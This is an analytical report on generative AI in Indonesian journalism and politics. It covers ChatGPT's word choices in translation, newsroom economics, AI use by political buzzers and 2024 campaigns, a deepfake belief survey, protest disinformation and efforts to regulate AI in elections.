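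ChatGPT wrote the verbs for "hit" and "run over" with the prefix *ter-*, which marks an action as accidental. The usual alternative, *di-*, would not have ruled out intent. People disagreed about whether the driver meant to do it, because videos showed the vehicle stopping briefly after it struck Affan and then accelerating over him. The Indonesian Wikipedia page that ChatGPT cited used *di-*. When the journalists asked directly whether it had been an accident, ChatGPT set out the competing accounts.

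So ChatGPT had the disagreement available, but its first answer still settled it through the choice of a prefix. English has no such prefix, so an analyst who read only a translation could miss the change. A summary of 200 tweets could make the same change, replacing *di-* in angry posts with *ter-*. This single exchange with a 2025 model doesn't show how often such shifts occur, but it suggests that anyone checking a summary should compare its verbs with those in the posts.

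### Jobs and readers

The Press Council counted about 1,200 media workers laid off in 2023 and 2024. The layoffs coincided with the spread of generative AI, but that is weak evidence that AI caused them. Advertisers had been moving their money to companies such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, for years. At the broadcaster iNews, AI helps a graphics department meet its targets after a round of cuts, so it filled an existing gap. AI more clearly replaced human work at Jakarta Globe, where the managing editor said it had removed the need to hire native English speakers. He won't rely on it for editorial work, though, because it gets facts wrong, including who the president is.

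Liputan6.com's managers hope to make their articles visible in AI-based search, but people have less reason to open an article that a chatbot or search engine has summarised, and fewer visits mean less advertising income. The Pulitzer Center analysis cites a median fall of 10% in visits from Google search in May and June 2025 compared with a year earlier. That figure covers 19 members of Digital Content Next, a publishers' association whose members include The New York Times, so it doesn't show how much traffic Indonesian sites have lost, though their visits have probably fallen too. In a 2025 international survey, Indonesians were among the three nationalities most comfortable with news made mostly by AI.

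AI companies' crawlers also add to Indonesian publishers' costs. Heru Tjatur, head of information technology at the country's online media association, estimated that serving these crawlers accounts for 20–30% of sites' infrastructure costs. The association was considering a system that would charge for each visit.

In June 2025 Tempo, Kompas, Republika and Hukumonline agreed to open their archives to the developers of Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian language model, in return for server capacity and staff training. Tjatur, who is also Tempo's chief technology officer, argues that AI developers' constant need for new data will keep news organisations relevant. The media researcher Sofie Syarief considers server capacity and training too little in return for decades of reporting, and thinks the outlets will lose if they get nothing more.

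## What could buzzers and election campaigns do with generative AI?

Fahmi set out his view of AI in politics at an ISEAS webinar on 21 July 2023, seven months before Indonesia's presidential and legislative elections. A day earlier, the consultant Yose Rizal had launched Pemilu.AI in Jakarta and called it the world's first campaign platform based on generative AI, according to Tempo's *Artificial Intelligence-based Campaign Platform PEMILU.AI Launched for 2024 General Elections* (2023).

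According to ISEAS's (2023) summary of the talk, Fahmi said that AI systems learn from data people give them, which is often biased, and that people can use the results to promote a slanted view of a candidate. He also saw a legitimate use for candidates, who can generate content with AI to post more often, reach more people and become more visible.

But people with little understanding of AI can use the same tools to produce fake images, comments and dialogues that promote a political agenda. Fake dialogues give a false impression of engagement and reduce personal contact, and they can go wrong when the program misinterprets the post it is answering. Fahmi feared that an overwhelming amount of low-quality content would distort voters' view of the candidates. He therefore wanted a national and a global body to regulate AI, in campaigns and everywhere else.

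The good and bad uses of generative AI both consist of posting more. Voters know who is talking when a candidate's own account publishes a hundred AI-written posts. If the same posts appear under the names of a hundred invented citizens, they also falsely suggest that the candidate is popular. That second use is a fair description of a buzzer's job, though ISEAS's summary doesn't use the word "buzzer".

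The other speaker, Khoirunnisa Nur Agustyati of the election watchdog Perludem, also worried about the lack of rules but focused more on preparing voters. She said hoaxes appeared only on election day in 2014, but circulated throughout the 2019 campaign and fed a distrust that was evident in the riots after the results. Because debunking had failed in 2019 once a hoax was out, she proposed "pre-debunking", or warning people before a hoax spreads. She also wanted voter education and more transparency about campaigning on social media.

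With seven months left, her plan was more practical because organising a warning takes weeks, while setting up a regulator takes years. Its weakness is that somebody has to guess the hoax in advance, though this is sometimes easy. The Star's *Jokowi deepfakes?* recalls that hoaxes around the 2019 election accused President Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi, of being ethnic Chinese and a communist. Before the 2024 vote, a deepfake (an AI-made or AI-altered clip of a real person) echoed the first claim by showing him giving a speech in fluent Mandarin.

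### A buzzer's working day

*Political Buzzer Networks as Threat to Indonesian Democracy* (Halimatusa’diyah and Adam, 2024) draws on interviews with buzzers about how they work. Many are university students recruited by older members of their student organisations. A leader sets the day's themes and hashtags, and the buzzers turn these into text, images and videos for several fake accounts. They usually have to produce one or two pieces a day, or three when a client has an urgent request. The work takes an hour or two and pays 2 to 3.5 million rupiah a month.

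At two pieces a day, six days a week, that comes to roughly 38,000 to 67,000 rupiah a piece, or about US$2.50 to US$4. A language model writes a short post for a fraction of a cent. But writing is only part of the cost, because the accounts still have to get past the platform's checks and find readers. A client who replaces students with software also has fewer people who could talk about the job.

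AI also makes it easier to vary a message. *Strategies of seduction on social media*, by Sastramidjaja and Alauddin, describes how repetition gave buzzers away in 2024. After the first presidential debate, many tweets suddenly appeared with the line "Our Prabowo, our choice" and the same hashtag. Other users ignored such posts or remarked that the buzzers were at it again. A language model can express one message in hundreds of ways, so readers lose this clue. Analysts can still check when posts appear and who reposts whom.

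Generative AI may change how buzzers reply to posts more than any other part of their work. Older bots could paste a stock answer under a post, but a chatbot can respond to what the post is about. If buzzers' accounts chat with ordinary users, Drone Emprit's maps could show lines between the two, making the buzzers' cluster look less like a separate group. An analyst could avoid this by mapping only reposts, but would then miss the conversations.

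It is hard to tell how far buzzers have already made this change. Global Voices' *How AI is used to influence global elections* (2026) reports that political persuasion companies are experimenting with AI at scale to make their methods cheaper and more automated. In Indonesia, Ika Idris of Monash University analysed nearly 35,000 posts on X from late July 2026. Almost all came from accounts whose patterns "would have been almost impossible to carry out manually", according to The Star's *Hoaxes threaten to derail anti-govt protests* (2026). This is good evidence of automation, but the simple bots that Fahmi described in 2021 could leave the same patterns, so it is only weak evidence of generative AI. Some of the false posts that the news agency AFP debunked that summer were just old footage of crowds and fires with new claims attached.

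### What the 2024 campaigns did with AI

Campaigns soon put generative AI to the legitimate use Fahmi had described. Reuters reported in February 2024, in a story carried by Rappler, that Prabowo Subianto's campaign had used the image generator Midjourney to depict him, a 72-year-old former general, as a chubby-cheeked cartoon. His new image was *gemoy*, slang for cute and cuddly. The cartoon appeared on billboards across the country and featured prominently in TikTok posts that together had about 19 billion views. The campaign's volunteer arm also built an AI platform to help its 15,000 "cyber troop" volunteers follow online opinion and share AI-made pictures. Yose Rizal said he had sold Pemilu.AI's services to 700 legislative candidates, a figure Reuters could not confirm.

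Prabowo's campaign withdrew a chatbot shortly after its launch because it gave the state ideology, Pancasila, seven principles instead of five, the kind of error Fahmi had expected. But three election watchers told Reuters that, as of the week before the vote, they had not seen AI spread false information at scale. One of them, Aribowo Sasmito of the fact-checking group Mafindo, said disinformation was limited compared with 2019. Much of the AI content that spread was cheerful and came openly from the campaigns.

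Fahmi presented his analysis of the campaign on 24 April 2024, again at ISEAS. According to ISEAS (2024), he found that Prabowo dominated TikTok with the cuddly grandfather persona. Prabowo started late there but overtook Ganjar Pranowo, who had been posting about his overnight stays in residents' homes. Anies Baswedan did well on X with events where audiences questioned him, but X was among the platforms with the fewest monthly users. Fahmi attributed the success of Prabowo's content to positioning, content strategy, riding the wave and unconventional methods.

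ISEAS's summary mentions AI only as a research tool that Fahmi used, and one with limits. When he studied reactions to *Dirty Vote*, a documentary about the election, he found that AI could not distinguish posts attacking the film from posts attacking the conduct it revealed, though these express opposite opinions. Fahmi also had people check the data.

Sentiment on a social media platform may also reveal little about how people will vote. Sastramidjaja and Alauddin cite Drone Emprit's analysis of Twitter during the debates, in which Prabowo drew the most negative sentiment and Anies the most positive. Many users concluded that Anies had a real chance, but polls had put Prabowo far ahead all along, and he won by a landslide.

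### Seeing, believing and voting

The best figures on deepfakes are in Muhtadi and Wihardja's *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (2024). They surveyed a representative sample of about 2,000 voters in November 2023 and again in February 2024, just before the election. In the second round, interviewers played everyone two deepfakes. In one, the party chairman Surya Paloh seemed to scold Anies, whom his party backed. In the other, Prabowo seemed to give a speech in Arabic, which would have appealed to Muslim voters.

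Of all respondents, 23.2% had already seen the Paloh clip and 17.6% believed the conversation had happened. For the Arabic speech, 18.6% had seen the video and 28.2% believed the speech was real, so at least 9.6% believed it without having seen the video before the interview. The 28.2% therefore measures how many people the video could fool, which is more than it fooled during the campaign.

Muhtadi and Wihardja then asked who believed the clips. They used each person's stated likelihood of voting for a candidate, from 0 to 10, as measured before the campaign, so that the deepfakes could not have caused it. They also adjusted for age, gender, income, education and religion. The results are odds ratios. The odds of believing are

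odds = p / (1 − p)

where *p* is the probability of believing, and a ratio below 1 means that the odds fall as support for the candidate rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people who rate Anies at 0 believe the Paloh clip, which is odds of 0.25. With a ratio of 0.95 per point, the odds for someone who rates him at 10 are 0.25 × 0.95^10 ≈ 0.15, or a probability of about 13%.

People who leaned towards Anies were less likely to believe the clip that embarrassed him, and the result was statistically significant. Supporters of Anies and Ganjar also seemed more sceptical of the Arabic speech, but that result was significant only at a looser threshold. Prabowo's supporters were no more likely than others to believe it.

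If this pattern holds generally, a deepfake mainly convinces people who did not intend to vote for its victim, so the victim loses few votes. It could still sway undecided voters. The survey did not measure whether anyone changed their vote, and Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Wihardja co-wrote, calls the effect on votes uncertain.

CSIS is more confident, describing buzzers and misinformation as instrumental in electing Prabowo, but it gives no evidence about votes. Prabowo's support did grow from around 40% before the campaign to over 50% by February, while the cartoons were circulating widely. But in the same months Jokowi, a popular president whose son was Prabowo's running mate, openly backed him, and the polls can't separate the effect of his backing from that of the cartoons.

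### Volume or conversation?

Fahmi warned about both a flood of content and fake dialogues. Which is more worrying depends on how much each one sways a voter and how many voters it reaches.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open conversation with a campaign's chatbot changes the mind of one voter in 50, and a glance at a buzzer's post changes one in 5,000. If these effects add up, buzzers need 100 readers to match each conversation, and software could reach that many. The real rates can't be taken from the deepfake survey or Drone Emprit's counts, because neither measured changed votes.

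The sum also leaves out the effect Fahmi described, in which hundreds of friendly comments make a candidate look popular. That may work on people whom no single comment would persuade. The tactic is also used outside elections. Saadah, Mursalim and Beta (2026), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion Representation in Government Social Media Comment Columns*, found signs of inauthentic accounts among the comments on the East Kalimantan provincial government's Instagram page.

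The closest thing to an open conversation in 2024 was a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about Anies's policies. Anies lost, but he was far behind before the chatbot existed, and it ran on much weaker models than those of 2026. Fulcrum expects campaigns to use chatbots to talk one-to-one with large numbers of voters.

### Waves of protest

Searches found no later remark by Fahmi that connects buzzers with generative AI. He discussed buzzer-like activity again in August 2025, when crowds in Jakarta demanded the dissolution of parliament. *'Drone Emprit' links negative coverage of parliament to DPR dismissal narrative* (Nugroho, 2025) reports that Fahmi traced the demand to X and YouTube on 15 August, Facebook and Instagram on 19 August, and TikTok on 22 August, three days before the protest. He saw signs that groups were amplifying it, and said people were asking whether these accounts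 were joining the trend or creating it. He also pointed to real anger over legislators' housing allowance of 50 million rupiah a month.

Dates like these show that the idea was online before the protest, but not that the amplifiers brought anyone onto the streets. A fabricated clip of a top official also circulated. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People* argues that a deepfake can feel truer than an official correction when it seems to confirm people's own experience. That fits the 2024 survey, in which belief depended partly on what people already thought of the candidates.

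Drone Emprit later joined four news organisations to investigate posts about the protests. The Jakarta Post (2026) reports that the group found hundreds of posts and articles, nearly half in foreign languages, blaming Western entities such as the billionaire George Soros for the unrest. The group concluded that pro-Russia and pro-China actors might have been involved. The European Union backed the programme that supported the work, which is relevant because the finding concerns anti-Western propaganda.

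Some campaigns work by intimidating or harassing people, without needing to persuade anyone. A student organiser told AFP in 2026 that false reports of arrests and protest locations were probably meant to scare people away. Amnesty International's *Military silences dissent with disinformation campaigns branding activists and journalists ‘foreign agents’* (2026) describes months of coordinated posts against the activist Andrie Yunus, from dozens of military-styled accounts and hundreds of anonymous ones. In March 2026 he suffered severe burns in an acid attack, and investigators arrested four military officers. If generative AI made posts cheaper to produce, it would also lower the cost of this kind of harassment, which a study of votes would not measure.

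### The call for regulation

A month before Fahmi asked for a regulator, the election commission had declined to regulate AI in the 2024 campaign. It said AI was beyond its remit and candidates could use it as long as they broke no existing law (Suhenda, 2023, *KPU won’t regulate AI campaigning, leaving voters to tell between facts, lies*). The communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics later in 2023, but it was not binding.

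*Urgensi Pengaturan Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Undang-Undang Pemilu* (Hadi and Gandryani, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the law since then. As of November 2025, Indonesia had no AI law, and its Election Law had no provision on AI. The Election Law's list of forbidden campaign conduct includes insults and incitement but not deepfakes, and it applies only to candidates, parties and their official campaign teams. The election supervisory body therefore struggles to act against unregistered supporters, and a campaign can deny responsibility for them.

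The Constitutional Court has filled one gap by ruling that the pictures candidates campaign with must be original and recent, without excessive manipulation by AI. The ruling clearly covers a photograph in which AI has made a candidate look twenty years younger. It is less clear whether the ruling covers an obvious cartoon, and it does not address AI-written comments.

The Jakarta Post's *Why governing algorithmic politics in electoral law matters* (2025) urged Parliament to go further when it revises the Election Law. EngageMedia's *2025 is Indonesia’s year of AI-ing dangerously* (2026) cites a *Kompas* article on government plans to turn AI guidelines and a road map into a presidential regulation. It is unclear whether either change had taken effect by late 2026.

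Fulcrum recommends compulsory labels on AI-made political content. These would help, but perhaps not much. The Golkar party labelled its 2024 deepfakes of former president Suharto, who died in 2008, as AI-generated, but 14.5% of people in the ISEAS survey still thought his speech was authentic. It isn't clear whether the respondents saw the label.

In April 2024 Fahmi said that rules for social media campaigns should ensure fairness without breaching freedom of speech. That is difficult when the state both regulates the contest and takes part in it. At the 2021 seminar that Tempo reported, Fahmi included governments and the military among those who control cyber troops, and CSIS accuses the Indonesian government of acting only against buzzers who challenge its interests. Halimatusa'diyah and Adam note that no law explicitly bans buzzing, but that police can already use the electronic information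 law against buzzers who spread false and harmful content. In August 2026 Jakarta police announced that they had detained nine people for allegedly spreading disinformation about possible riots. They said some had received orders or payment, but did not disclose who was behind it.

At the 2021 seminar, Fahmi favoured telling the public when buzzers were targeting them and which stories were hoaxes. This is closer to Khoirunnisa's approach than to a regulator's, and it needs no new law. The existing rule closest to his concern about false engagement limits each election contestant to 20 registered social media accounts per platform. It doesn't mention AI, and a buzzer outside the official campaign can ignore it.
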